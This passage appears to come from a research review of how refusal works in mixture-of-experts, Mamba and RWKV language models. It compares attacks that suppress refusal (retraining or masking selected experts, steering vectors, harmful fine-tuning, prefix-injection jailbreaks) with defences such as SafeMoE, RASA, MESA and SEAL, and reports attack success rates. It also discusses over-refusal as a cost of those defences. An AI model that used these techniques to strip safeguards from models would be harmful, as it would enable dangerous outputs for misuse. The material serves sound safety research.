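The random control also differs from the main experiment in ways other than the experts' role. Retraining random experts lowered DeepSeek's MMLU score from 58.3% to 35.3%, while retraining the selected ones lowered it only to 50.1%. The 8.2% may therefore be low partly because retraining damaged the model so much that it could no longer give specific answers. How heavily the experts are used probably matters too, as it did for the random controls in the masking studies. When the researchers chose experts only by how heavily they were used on harmful prompts, without subtracting their use on harmless prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 58.5%, almost as high as for the main method. Retraining a heavily used expert might also teach the model to comply, even if that expert had no particular role in refusing before.

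The steering experiments in *RARE* are better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues suppressed refusal while keeping the router's scores close to their original values. A model can therefore stop refusing without a large change in its routing. Routing may still play a part in ordinary refusals, since a steering vector added at many layers could overwhelm a signal from specially selected experts.

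### Do routing differences identify the right experts?

Marbut and colleagues independently tested the "safety expert" idea, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. For the last five tokens of each prompt, they counted how often each expert had the highest score in its layer, then subtracted the harmless rate from the harmful one. In GPT-OSS, most experts had nearly the same rate on both sets, but a few had very different rates. They reasoned that if those few experts were responsible for refusal, steering vectors taken from them should work better than vectors from other experts.

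They compared experts with large routing differences, in either direction, to randomly chosen experts that had small ones. The table gives each group's average ASR, with the large-difference group first.

| Model | No system prompt | Short safety prompt | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32% and 12% | 20% and 10% | 19% and 13% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% and 23% | 4% and 21% | 6% and 13% |
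| OLMoE | 27% and 28% | 33% and 27% | 41% and 41% |

Routing differences predicted better steering vectors only in GPT-OSS, where the advantage was statistically significant under all three system prompts. In Mixtral, the random experts did better when there was a system prompt. These ASRs come from short responses to 25 prompts, so the individual numbers are imprecise, but a second check had a similar result. Marbut and colleagues looked for the expert whose vector was most similar to the successful whole-layer vector. Depending on the system prompt, that expert ranked between 134th and 269th of 1,024 by routing difference in OLMoE, and between 56th and 288th of 768 in GPT-OSS. Mixtral was less consistent, with ranks of 1, 17 and 155 out of 256.

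Marbut and colleagues conclude that routing statistics and effective steering reflect different signals. The equation above suggests why. An expert's steering vector is the difference between its average outputs, $o_H - o_L$, which is the change inside the expert. The routing difference is closely related to $w_H - w_L$, which is in the equation's other term. An expert that produced the same refusal signal every time the router selected it, like expert 4 in the example, would have a steering vector of zero, so it would fail the steering test even though it is the kind of expert the routing view predicts.

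The test therefore shows that routing differences are a poor guide to steering vectors outside GPT-OSS, but it can't rule out that experts with large differences contribute to refusal. Masking experts tests this more directly, and masking selected experts has lowered refusal in several models.

Marbut and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their routing differences identify experts that detect harm, while steering works best on experts that produce the refusal. Lai and colleagues similarly distinguished detection and control groups of experts in *SAFEx*. The distinction is plausible because dense models also seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. But Marbut's team took routing counts and steering vectors from the last tokens of the prompt, so their data can't show whether different experts become important once the model starts to answer.

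### Counting one expert or all of them

The apparent concentration in GPT-OSS also depends on counting only the top-ranked expert. On average, the first of the four experts selected for a token has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. For example, four experts might score 2.03, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00 on a harmless prompt, and a harmful prompt might raise the last score to 2.04. A count of top-ranked experts would then show a complete switch from the first expert to the fourth, although the same four would process the token with almost the same weights.

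When Marbut and colleagues counted all the selected experts, the entropy of the routing differences in GPT-OSS rose by 38%. Entropy is low when a few experts account for most of the difference and high when many do. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent concentration disappears. Some seems to remain, because the entropy in GPT-OSS was only about 2.0, compared with 3.2 in Mixtral, which has a third as many experts.

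The overlap measure in Zhang's probes can hide a difference in routing, whereas the count of top-ranked experts can exaggerate one. The overlap measure always compares eight experts per layer, but GPT-OSS uses only four per token and DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses six routed ones. In GPT-OSS, an expert could move from sixth place to third and begin to process tokens without changing the list of eight. The most informative count would include exactly the experts that the model uses, weighted by how much each contributes.

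Lower-ranked experts can matter for refusal. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues removed about a third of the selected experts, starting with the lowest-ranked. Under the jailbreak prompt, the attack success rate rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Counting only the top-ranked expert would have missed all the experts they removed. Two other models, Moonlight and Qwen3, became safer. The three models that became less safe don't rescale the weights of the remaining experts, so part of the effect could come from weakening the layer's overall contribution, regardless of what the removed experts normally do.

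### Harmful topics and harmful intentions

Many studies of safety experts compare harmful requests with everyday instructions, and the two differ in much more than harm. The harmful requests tend to be about hacking, weapons or fraud, while the harmless ones might ask for a recipe or a summary. If routing follows topic, researchers using this comparison will mistake experts that specialise in computing or chemistry for safety experts.

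In the earlier table, harmful requests had a JSD of 0.52 from coding requests and 0.71 from translation requests, five to seven times the 0.10 between harmful requests and their matched rewrites. Most of the difference in an unmatched comparison could therefore have nothing to do with harm. This problem affects researchers on both sides, since Marbut and colleagues used separate collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and so did Zhang and colleagues when they chose which experts to retrain.

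Routing differences can be small even when the harmful and harmless prompts aren't matched by topic. In a small study of Mixtral, Siddiky classified 216 of the 256 experts as shared between the two sets of prompts, 18 as favouring harmful prompts and 22 as favouring harmless ones. He set the thresholds by hand after inspecting the data, so the exact counts mean little.

Even with matched topics, harm and refusal would be hard to separate, because models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that supply the start of the model's answer, sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words. A Qwen model refused every harmful prompt, but also 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without them. These refused harmless prompts could help show whether an expert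 detects harm or produces refusals. An expert that detects harm should be less active on them than on harmful prompts, while one that produces refusals should be equally active on both.

### Swapping the routes

The most direct test would swap the routing of two prompts with the same topic and number of tokens, a harmful one that the model refuses and a harmless one that it answers. An experimenter would record which experts the router selects for each prompt and the weights it assigns them, then run each prompt with the other's routing.

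| Prompt | Routing | If routing determines refusal | If the experts compute it internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | From the harmless prompt | The model answers | The model refuses |
| Harmless | From the harmful prompt | The model refuses | The model answers |

Borrowed routing might disrupt the model no matter where it comes from, so a control should use routing from a reworded version of the same request. The judge would also need to count incoherent output separately, because when Zhang and colleagues re-tested SteerMoE, many of the apparent successes were due to damage to the model. Swapping the routing only in the prompt in one test, and only in the first few tokens of the answer in another, would help separate how the model detects harm from how it produces a refusal.

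None of these studies made such a swap. *RARE* kept the routing and changed the activations, while SteerMoE forced the same list of experts on every prompt. A swap between matched prompts would change the routing only where the model itself routes the two differently. The share of refusals it removed would estimate how much refusal depends on routing in that model, and that share might well differ between GPT-OSS and Mixtral.

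## Can safety training make sparse models harder to disable?

If the refusals of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model depend on a limited set of experts, or on the routes to them, a developer can try to remove that weakness through training. Proposed methods penalise changes in how the model routes harmful prompts, retrain the experts that jailbreaks reach, or spread refusal across more experts, including those that process every token. All these defences lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in at least some of their designers' tests, but they offer much less protection against someone who has the weights and can change the experts.

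The attacks a defence must withstand depend on the attacker's access to the model. A user of a hosted model can only write prompts. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also supply training data, but the provider runs the training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can reroute its tokens, disable its neurons or retrain it. They can also switch off safeguards that act while the model runs, such as MASCing or the safety setting of SteerMoE.

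### Keeping harmful prompts on their usual route

*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song et al., 2025) introduces SafeMoE, a defense for fine-tuning services, where a customer's data may include harmful examples that undo the model's safety training. The researchers found that fine-tuning on such data also changed how models routed harmful prompts. Even fine-tuning on ordinary instructions changed this routing and made the models less safe.

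SafeMoE penalises this change. Before training, the provider records the router's scores at the last token of each of 100 harmful prompts. Let $r_l(x \mid w)$ be the scores in layer $l$ for prompt $x$ under the current weights $w$, and let $w_0$ be the original weights. The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \underset{x,\,l}{\text{mean}}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{softmax}\frac{r_l(x \mid w_0)}{\tau} \,\Big\|\, \text{softmax}\frac{r_l(x \mid w)}{\tau}\right).$$

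The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less similar. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. In the earlier four-expert example, the router gave expert 2 a weight of 0.032 and expert 4 a weight of 0.237 for the harmful token. If fine-tuning made the router treat that token like the harmless one, the two weights would swap, and with $\tau$ = 1 the penalty would be (0.237 − 0.032) × ln(0.237 / 0.032) = 0.41.

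The table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that led to an unsafe response. The first three models were trained on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
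| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

On the first three models, the best of four defences designed for dense models still left ASRs of 13%, 11% and 25%. SafeMoE did less well, with an ASR of 17%, when OLMoE was fine-tuned to write database queries instead of summaries. SafeMoE kept accuracy on the customer's task within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning and added about 2% to the training time. The attack data was not designed with the defence in mind.

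These results don't establish that preserving the routing preserved the refusals. Routing drift and unsafe answers increased together during training, but many other changes would have increased too. In the main tests, Kim and colleagues trained only the attention weights, not the router or experts, so routing could change only because the router received different inputs. To reduce the penalty, training has to move those inputs back towards their original values, which may also restore a refusal direction. The steering experiments in *RARE* suppressed refusal while holding routing almost fixed, so preserving the routing doesn't guarantee refusal.

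### A protected route to an altered expert

SafeMoE's penalty on routing doesn't directly limit changes inside an expert. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that the experts compute refusal internally, tested SafeMoE against RASET, their attack that retrains a few selected experts. They counted an attack as successful only if the harmful answer was readable and specific. SafeMoE reduced the average attack success rate across three models from 61.2% to 46.2%, so the attack still succeeded about three quarters as often as it did without the defence. The rate fell from 71.5% to 53.5% in Qwen3, from 61.5% to 44.5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 50.5% to 40.5% in OLMoE. Zhang's team attribute the reduction to the penalty, which they say left the experts less room to change.

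SafeMoE did much better in one of Kim's tests, which also allowed the experts to change. When every weight in OLMoE could be trained, the penalty reduced unsafe responses from 58% to 2%. Much of the gap is probably due to the different purposes of the training. Kim's customer supplied summaries with some harmful examples mixed in, while RASET trains its chosen experts specifically to stop refusing.

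Someone who runs their own training could also leave out the penalty. The 46.2% therefore applies only to an attacker who keeps it, and without it the figure would return to 61.2%. The test is more relevant to a fine-tuning service, where a provider might enforce the penalty but still let customers' data change the experts.

### Training the experts that jailbreaks reach

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RASA, a method that changes the experts themselves. When a developer trains all the weights to refuse jailbreaks, the model can reduce its loss by sending those prompts to experts that already produce refusals. The experts that helped it answer those prompts may barely change, and a different prompt could reach them again. Liang and colleagues call this an "alignment shortcut".

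To find the experts to retrain, the researchers paired harmful requests that the model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. As in SteerMoE, they scored each expert by the difference between two rates of use, here its rate on the successful jailbreaks minus its rate on the refused requests. The paper calls the high-scoring experts "safety-critical experts", although the model uses them more when it answers harmful requests than when it refuses them.

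Training alternates between two steps. The first freezes the router and teaches the selected experts to refuse the jailbroken prompts. The second freezes the experts and adjusts the router so that, on average, jailbroken prompts follow the same routes as the plain requests that the model refuses. Without the second step, the router starts sending harmless prompts to the newly trained experts, and the model refuses too many of them.

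After training against three jailbreak methods together, OLMoE's ASR was at most 2% on each, down from between 53% and 90%. Qwen3's fell to zero from between 91% and 96%. (The paper reports the share of harmless responses, and the ASRs here are the remainder.)

To check for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded how the original OLMoE routed each jailbroken prompt, then forced the retrained models to route it the same way.

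| Jailbreak | Original model | All weights trained | Same, original routing | RASA | Same, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 53% | 1% | 39% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepInception | 90% | 0% | 46% | 0% | 4% |
| Persuasion | 76% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 4% |

Restoring the original routes undid 51% to 73% of the improvement from ordinary safety training. This is some of the best evidence that routing can affect refusal, at least after this kind of training. The comparison favours RASA, though, because its router training keeps routing close to the original. On these prompts, ordinary training had changed the routing five to nine times as much as RASA had, so restoring it disrupted the ordinarily trained model more.

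In another test, restoring the selected experts' original weights raised the RASA model's attack success rate from 0% to 69%, while restoring the same number of random experts raised it only to 8%. This shows that the improvement is in the retrained experts and not just the router. It doesn't show that retraining other experts would have worked less well, because RASA had never changed most of the random experts, so restoring those had no effect.

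The selection also wasn't very narrow. It included between 234 and 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, all in the first six layers, which contain only 384. But SafeMoE worked about as well in the same model when it penalised only the upper half of the layers. The two findings are compatible because a late router's input depends on every earlier layer, so a penalty applied late also constrains the earlier layers.

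RASA's protection depends heavily on which jailbreaks are used in training. Liang's team report that training against one method also helps against others, but their results are mixed. After training only on persuasion, Qwen3 still answered 100% of FlipAttack prompts and 94% of DeepInception prompts, about the same as before training. Training on FlipAttack lowered its attack success rate (ASR) on DeepInception to 50%. On a fixed set of jailbreaks spread over several messages, the ASR was 32% for the fully trained OLMoE and 24% for the fully trained Qwen3. Against an attacker that adapted its messages during the conversation, even an extended version of RASA failed about half the time.

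The researchers also built an attack that took the defence into account. The attacker, who could read OLMoE's weights but change only the prompt, added text optimised to make the model answer while avoiding the retrained experts. The attack succeeded on 85% of prompts against the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. The result covers only one attack on one small model, but the test is harder than a fixed list of jailbreaks.

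### Spreading refusal over more experts

Another approach is to spread refusal across more experts, so that an attacker has to disable more of them. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MESA* that prompts about safety activated experts more unevenly than general prompts did. They concluded that refusal is concentrated in too few experts and trained additional experts to support it.

They selected experts of moderate importance. An expert that the model already uses heavily for safety needs little rerouting but has little room to improve. A rarely used expert has spare capacity, but the router would have to change a lot to reach it, and small weight changes can easily damage it. The method therefore assigns each expert a penalty, which is high for both heavily used and rarely used experts. It then adjusts the router using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution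 into another with the lowest total penalty. This moves harmful prompts towards the chosen experts and keeps other prompts close to their old routes.

The published version of *SAFEX* contains a simpler repair, which fine-tunes chosen groups of experts and merges the updates into the model. Sun's team compared this repair with MESA on DeepSeek under F-SOUR, a general attack on routing that nobody had adapted to MESA. The attack success rate was 15.38% for *SAFEX*, 0% for MESA, and 22.73% for a model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that does not treat experts separately. The team also reports that MESA resisted the masking of random experts, or of the top five or ten safety experts, better than *SAFEX* or the unmodified model, with little loss of general ability.

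Te Lintelo's team masked about 700 experts in Qwen3 before its ASR peaked, so resistance to the loss of ten is weak evidence that a model would withstand a more persistent attacker. Unlike RASET, neither test altered the experts' weights.

### Building refusal into shared experts

Changing the router's selections can't remove shared experts. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trained only these experts. In the four-expert example, the harmful token's usual route added 1.57 to refusal and the harmless token's route added 0.39. If a shared expert added another 1.2 on harmful prompts, the layer would still add 1.59 after an attacker forced the harmful token onto the harmless route.

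SEAL uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. With $\pi$ for the trained model's probability of a response, $\pi_0$ for the original model's, $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ for a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

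Training lowers the loss by making the safe response more likely, relative to the unsafe one, than it was in the original model. The researchers trained small additions to the shared experts' weights, equal to at most 0.25% of the whole model's parameter count. SEAL++, a variant that discourages changes to neurons that already respond to harm, had mostly similar results.

Each cell below gives the ASR before and after SEAL. In the last column, the attacker disabled harm-related neurons in the routed experts and then used plain harmful prompts. The attacker knew the shared experts were protected and avoided them, but did not try to exploit how SEAL had trained them.

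| Model | Harmful prompts | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Routed neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 39.4% → 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 74.2% → 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 48.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 5.9% → 13.2% |

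The DeepSeek result is surprising because Wu's team had found that disabling selected neurons in the model's shared experts did not weaken refusal. Training can apparently add refusal to a part of the model that did not previously support it. Average scores on five benchmarks fell by less than one point in every model.

The defence backfired on Qwen3.5. With its routed neurons disabled, the protected model answered more harmful prompts than the original did. Qwen3.5's shared expert has 512 neurons, compared with 5,632 in Qwen1.5. Meng's team suggest that it is too small to compensate, and that training it may disturb the refusal mechanism in the routed experts. But the defence also raised GLM's ASR slightly, from 58.2% to 62.1%, when the same attack used jailbreak prompts. GLM's shared expert is three times as wide as Qwen3.5's, so size may not be the whole explanation.

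For Qwen1.5, training shared experts worked better than training routed ones. SEAL++, which trains shared experts, lowered the ASR on harmful prompts to 13.1%, while training a similar number of parameters in routed experts lowered it only to 22.2%. Training both kinds together lowered it to 4.8%, even when the attacker disabled neurons in both. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes this last result to combining SEAL with router-level defences, which Meng and colleagues leave to future work.

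### What the protection costs

A model can have a low ASR because it refuses too much. Liang's team tested for this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After training against all three jailbreaks, refusals of these prompts rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. Training all the weights led to refusal rates between 50% and 97%. Kim's and Meng's teams did not test for this. Their models still wrote summaries or answered exam questions, so they were not refusing everything, but neither task includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

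Spreading refusal over more experts does not have to slow a model down, since each token can still use the same number of experts. SEAL's additions merge into the existing weights, so they add no computation when the model runs. The greater risk is that the experts become less specialised, and Sun and colleagues argue that training every expert on the same safety data can overwrite the knowledge that made them different.

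The RASET attack experiments illustrate this risk. When Zhang's team trained all of DeepSeek's experts to comply, the model's MMLU score fell by 43 points to 15.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Training only the five selected experts lowered the score by about eight points. Training a model to refuse may be less destructive. RASA changed a quarter of OLMoE's experts, and most of the benchmark scores moved by no more than four points. But broad benchmarks could miss damage to a narrow skill, such as one language or one area of programming.

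Less specialisation might itself help the defender. If the same experts support both refusal and useful skills, disabling them also makes the model less useful, as masking did in Phi-3.5-MoE. But this may not protect against an attacker who removes a refusal direction from the residual stream, and none of the tests above included that attack.

### When the attacker has the weights

Someone with the weights can keep changing a model until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning on only 300 harmful examples gave the SEAL models ASRs between 47% and 87%. An attacker may not even need to defeat the defence, because SEAL adds protection to models that their developers have already released, and the attacker can download the original instead. This kind of protection matters most when a developer trains it into a model before release and never publishes an unprotected version.

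Even then, the realistic aim is to make an attack harder. Meng's team define the added difficulty as how many times more neurons an attacker must disable to reach the same attack success rate (ASR), and report a factor of at least 4.3 for DeepSeek. But they calculated that factor by dividing the original model's ASR of 73.7% by the protected model's 17.3%, with the attacker's effort held fixed. This ratio measures how much less often the same attack succeeds, not how many more neurons an attacker would have to disable to restore the original ASR. Disabling twice as many might be enough, or the model might become incoherent before the ASR recovers.

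A provider that keeps the weights private can promise more than one that releases them, because it decides which parameters fine-tuning on a customer's data can change. In most of Kim's tests, training updated only the attention parameters, so the experts that RASET retrains stayed fixed.

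## Where can refusal be read and steered in state-space and recurrent models?

A model without attention can still have a refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found one in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a chat model built entirely from state-space layers. Adding this direction made the model refuse most harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer about four times as many harmful ones. They also claim that the direction must be taken from the output of individual layers, because one taken from the residual stream breaks the model. The evidence for this is weaker, and many experiments on transformers suggest the opposite.

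### The selective scan

Mamba's mixer, the selective scan, keeps a running state $h$. For each token $t$ it takes an input $x_t$, updates the state and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

The model computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from each token, which is why the scan is called "selective". The step size $\Delta_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept and how strongly the new token enters. $B_t$ controls which parts of the state the input goes into, and $C_t$ controls which parts reach the output. $A$ and $D$ stay fixed after training. $A$ sets the basic rate of forgetting, and $D$ passes the current input straight to the output.

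Suppose the state is a single number and $A = -1$. A step of 0.1 keeps $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%, of the old state, while a step of 2 keeps $e^{-2}$, or 14%. If the old state is 5, the input is 3 and $B$ is 1, the small step gives 0.90 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8, close to the old state. The large step gives 0.14 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 6.7, nearly all of it from the new token. $C$ then determines how the state affects the current output. If $C$ and $D$ are both 0, the output is zero, but the state still holds the information for later tokens.

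A real layer runs thousands of these recurrences side by side. It multiplies their outputs by a gate, which it computes from the current token, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. If $z_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$ and $o_l$ is the layer's finished output, then

$$z_{l+1} = z_l + o_l.$$

Mamba has no separate MLP, so $o_l$ is everything the layer contributes.

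Work on factual recall suggests that $o_l$ is a sensible place to look for other behaviour. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) copied activations from a prompt about a basketball player into a prompt about a soccer player and measured how far the model's answer moved from soccer to basketball. Copying $o_l$ had a strong effect at the athlete's name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the later layers. Copying the scan output alone had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt.

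### Steering the stream and the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether ordinary steering works in recurrent models. They trained Mamba 2.8B and RWKV-v5 7B on a general chat dataset and compared them with two transformers of similar size. They tested the models on two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal. For each behaviour, they took the average activation at the answer letter when the answer showed the behaviour, subtracted the average when it didn't, and added multiples of this vector to the residual stream.

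In Mamba, steering had its largest effect on answers expressing a survival instinct, changing their probability by 0.15. The largest effect in the matched transformer was 0.2, on a different behaviour. Steering hardly changed refusal in the models with about 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it affected refusal less in RWKV than in Llama 2.

This is weak evidence against a refusal direction in recurrent models. Llama 2's developer had trained its chat version extensively for safety, but the recurrent models had only the general chat data. They may therefore have learned little refusal to steer. Choosing the letter beside a refusal is also a different task from refusing a request.

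Paulo and colleagues also introduced state steering, which applies the same subtraction to $h$ instead of the residual stream. It worked on both recurrent models. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either one alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

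The state offers something that attention doesn't. An experimenter who steers the stream normally adds the vector at every token, but a change to the state carries forward by itself. In one example, the researchers added a vector for "use French" to RWKV's state once, just before the reply, and the model wrote its whole story about a dog in French. In Mamba's equations, if the later inputs stay the same, the part of an added vector $v$ that remains after $n$ tokens is

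$$e^{A(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n)}\,v.$$

With $A = -1$, ten steps of 0.1 leave 37% of a change to the state, while a single step of 2 leaves 14%. How long the change lasts therefore depends on the text that follows, which sets the step sizes. The paper's free-text examples changed language, tone and subject, but not refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan did use a safety-trained state-space model, but they steered what its layers add to the residual stream and did not change the state.

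### Where the scan carries information about harm

Bosco and Srinivasan trained a separate probe on each part of the scan to find out which parts distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To control for the usual differences in length, phrasing and sentence structure between harmful and harmless prompts, they built matched pairs by putting harmful and harmless actions of equal length into the same sentence templates. A probe given only surface features of the text performed close to chance on these pairs.

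| What the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surface features of the text | 0.54 |
| Step size, $\Delta$ | 0.95 |
| Input selection, $B$ | 0.79 |
| Output selection, $C$ | 0.78 |
| Layer output | 0.99 |

The step size $\Delta$ is the most informative of the three selection quantities, but its probe also had far more values to work with. In this generation of Mamba, $B$ and $C$ typically have 16 values each per token, while $\Delta$ has thousands. Even the matched prompts name different actions, so words associated with harmful actions could help any of the probes.

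The step size $\Delta$ carries information about harm, but the model can refuse without it. After $\Delta$ was replaced with its overall average, so that it no longer depended on the token, a probe could still read harm perfectly from the layer output, and the model refused 23 of 24 harmful prompts, compared with 22 before. Fixing $B$ in the same way left 20 refusals. The test was small and changed only one quantity at a time, so the other quantities could have compensated.

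### Readable harm is not refusal

A model can represent harm without refusing. Bosco and Srinivasan probed five base Mamba models, which had no safety training. Probes at the step size detected harm with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

A classifier can detect harmful prompts before the model runs any layers. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) averaged the token embeddings of each prompt from the smallest base Mamba and trained a simple classifier on the averages. It reached an AUROC of 1.0 on three public collections of harmful prompts. Those prompts were not matched for wording, so much of the signal may be vocabulary. The score is therefore weak evidence about how a network handles harm, and even weaker evidence about whether it refuses.

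Codestral-Mamba is a code model that rarely refuses. A probe on its layer outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. But when Bosco and Srinivasan added the harmful-minus-harmless vector, the model never began to refuse, because the vector can amplify a refusal mechanism only if training has created one. Weak steering changed nothing, and strong steering produced gibberish.

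Even in a model that does refuse, the direction that best detects harm may not be the one that controls refusal. A probe looks for the most reliable difference, which need not be the largest. Suppose harmful activations exceed harmless ones by 4 in their first number and by 1 in their second. The first number varies a lot within each group, with a variance of 16, and the second very little, with a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each difference by one over its variance:

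$$\text{difference in means} = (4,\ 1), \qquad \text{probe} = \left(\tfrac{4}{16},\ \tfrac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.25,\ 4)$$

The difference in means points mostly along the first number and the probe mostly along the second. If later layers use the first number to produce a refusal, adding the probe's direction will have almost no effect on refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan state that their detector's direction does not control refusal in Falcon-Mamba, but they give no figure for that test.

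The difference in means controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba. Adding it to the layer outputs for every prompt raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 12% to 86%. Removing it raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 41.5%. These results meet both tests that Arditi and colleagues set for dense transformers, though refusal was less completely removed than in most of their models.

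### Estimating the direction at the write site

The write site is where a layer's output can be read before it is added to the residual stream. In Mamba, this output is $o_l$. For transformers, Bosco and Srinivasan mainly used the attention output. They argue that a refusal direction estimated at the write site works, while one estimated in the residual stream makes the model produce gibberish.

Their method computes a difference in means at each of eight layers, scales it to length one, and adds it with strength $\alpha$:

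$$o_l' = o_l + \alpha\,\hat{u}_l$$

Comparing this with steering in the residual stream could mislead, because the stream is the sum of everything so far and its activations are much larger. At the layer measured in Falcon-Mamba, activations had a typical length of 13.8 in the stream and 1.8 in the layer output. A difference in results might therefore come from where the vector was estimated, where it was added, or how large it was relative to its surroundings. To help separate these, the researchers kept the added vector's length the same and varied where it was estimated and where it was added. They used prefix injection, a published jailbreak that prescribes how the answer should begin, which succeeded about 98% of the time on both models without steering.

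| Vector estimated in | Vector added to | ASR, Falcon-Mamba | ASR, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The researchers conclude that the place of estimation matters and the place of addition does not. For Falcon-Mamba, the second half of that conclusion is true by arithmetic. The layer adds its output directly to the stream, so

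$$z_l + (o_l + \alpha\hat{u}_l) = (z_l + o_l) + \alpha\hat{u}_l,$$

and the two 6% results describe the same operation. The comparison is more informative in Mistral, where the attention output still has to pass through an MLP before the layer ends. The rates there, 15% and 23%, are close enough to be a chance difference with 100 prompts. At other strengths, however, the two places sometimes gave different results.

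Conditional activation steering, an earlier method that also uses a direction from the residual stream, had the same 100% attack success rate (ASR) on Falcon-Mamba, but only 10.5% of its outputs on these prompts were coherent. The vector damaged the model before it could produce a refusal, and the judge counted the broken text as compliance. The 100% therefore doesn't mean that the model answered every harmful request.

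Steering can work even at a site where tokens don't exchange information. In Mistral, a direction estimated and added at the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to zero, and the text remained fully coherent. In Falcon-Mamba, steering only the $D x_t$ term, which bypasses the state, lowered the ASR from 100% to 17.5%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 13.3% to 43.3%. Earlier layers have already brought information about the request to each token, so a term computed only from the current token can still carry that information.

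### Conflicting results in RWKV-6

RWKV-6 seems to provide the strongest support for the write-site claim. Each of its layers has a time mix, which carries information between tokens, and a channel mix, which processes each token much as an MLP does. Bosco and Srinivasan steered the output of each mix with a vector a quarter as long as the typical activation there, and the stream at the end of the layer with a vector four times as long as its typical activation. Without steering, prefix injection on 40 prompts had an ASR of 47.5%.

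| Place | Typical length | Length of added vector | ASR, refusal direction | ASR, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of layer (residual stream) | 519 | 2,076 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Time-mix output | 27 | 6.75 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Channel-mix output | 54 | 13.5 | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The time-mix result clearly depends on the direction, since a random vector of the same length made the model less safe. At the channel mix, a random vector produced most of the refusal direction's effect, so that result is weaker evidence about refusal.

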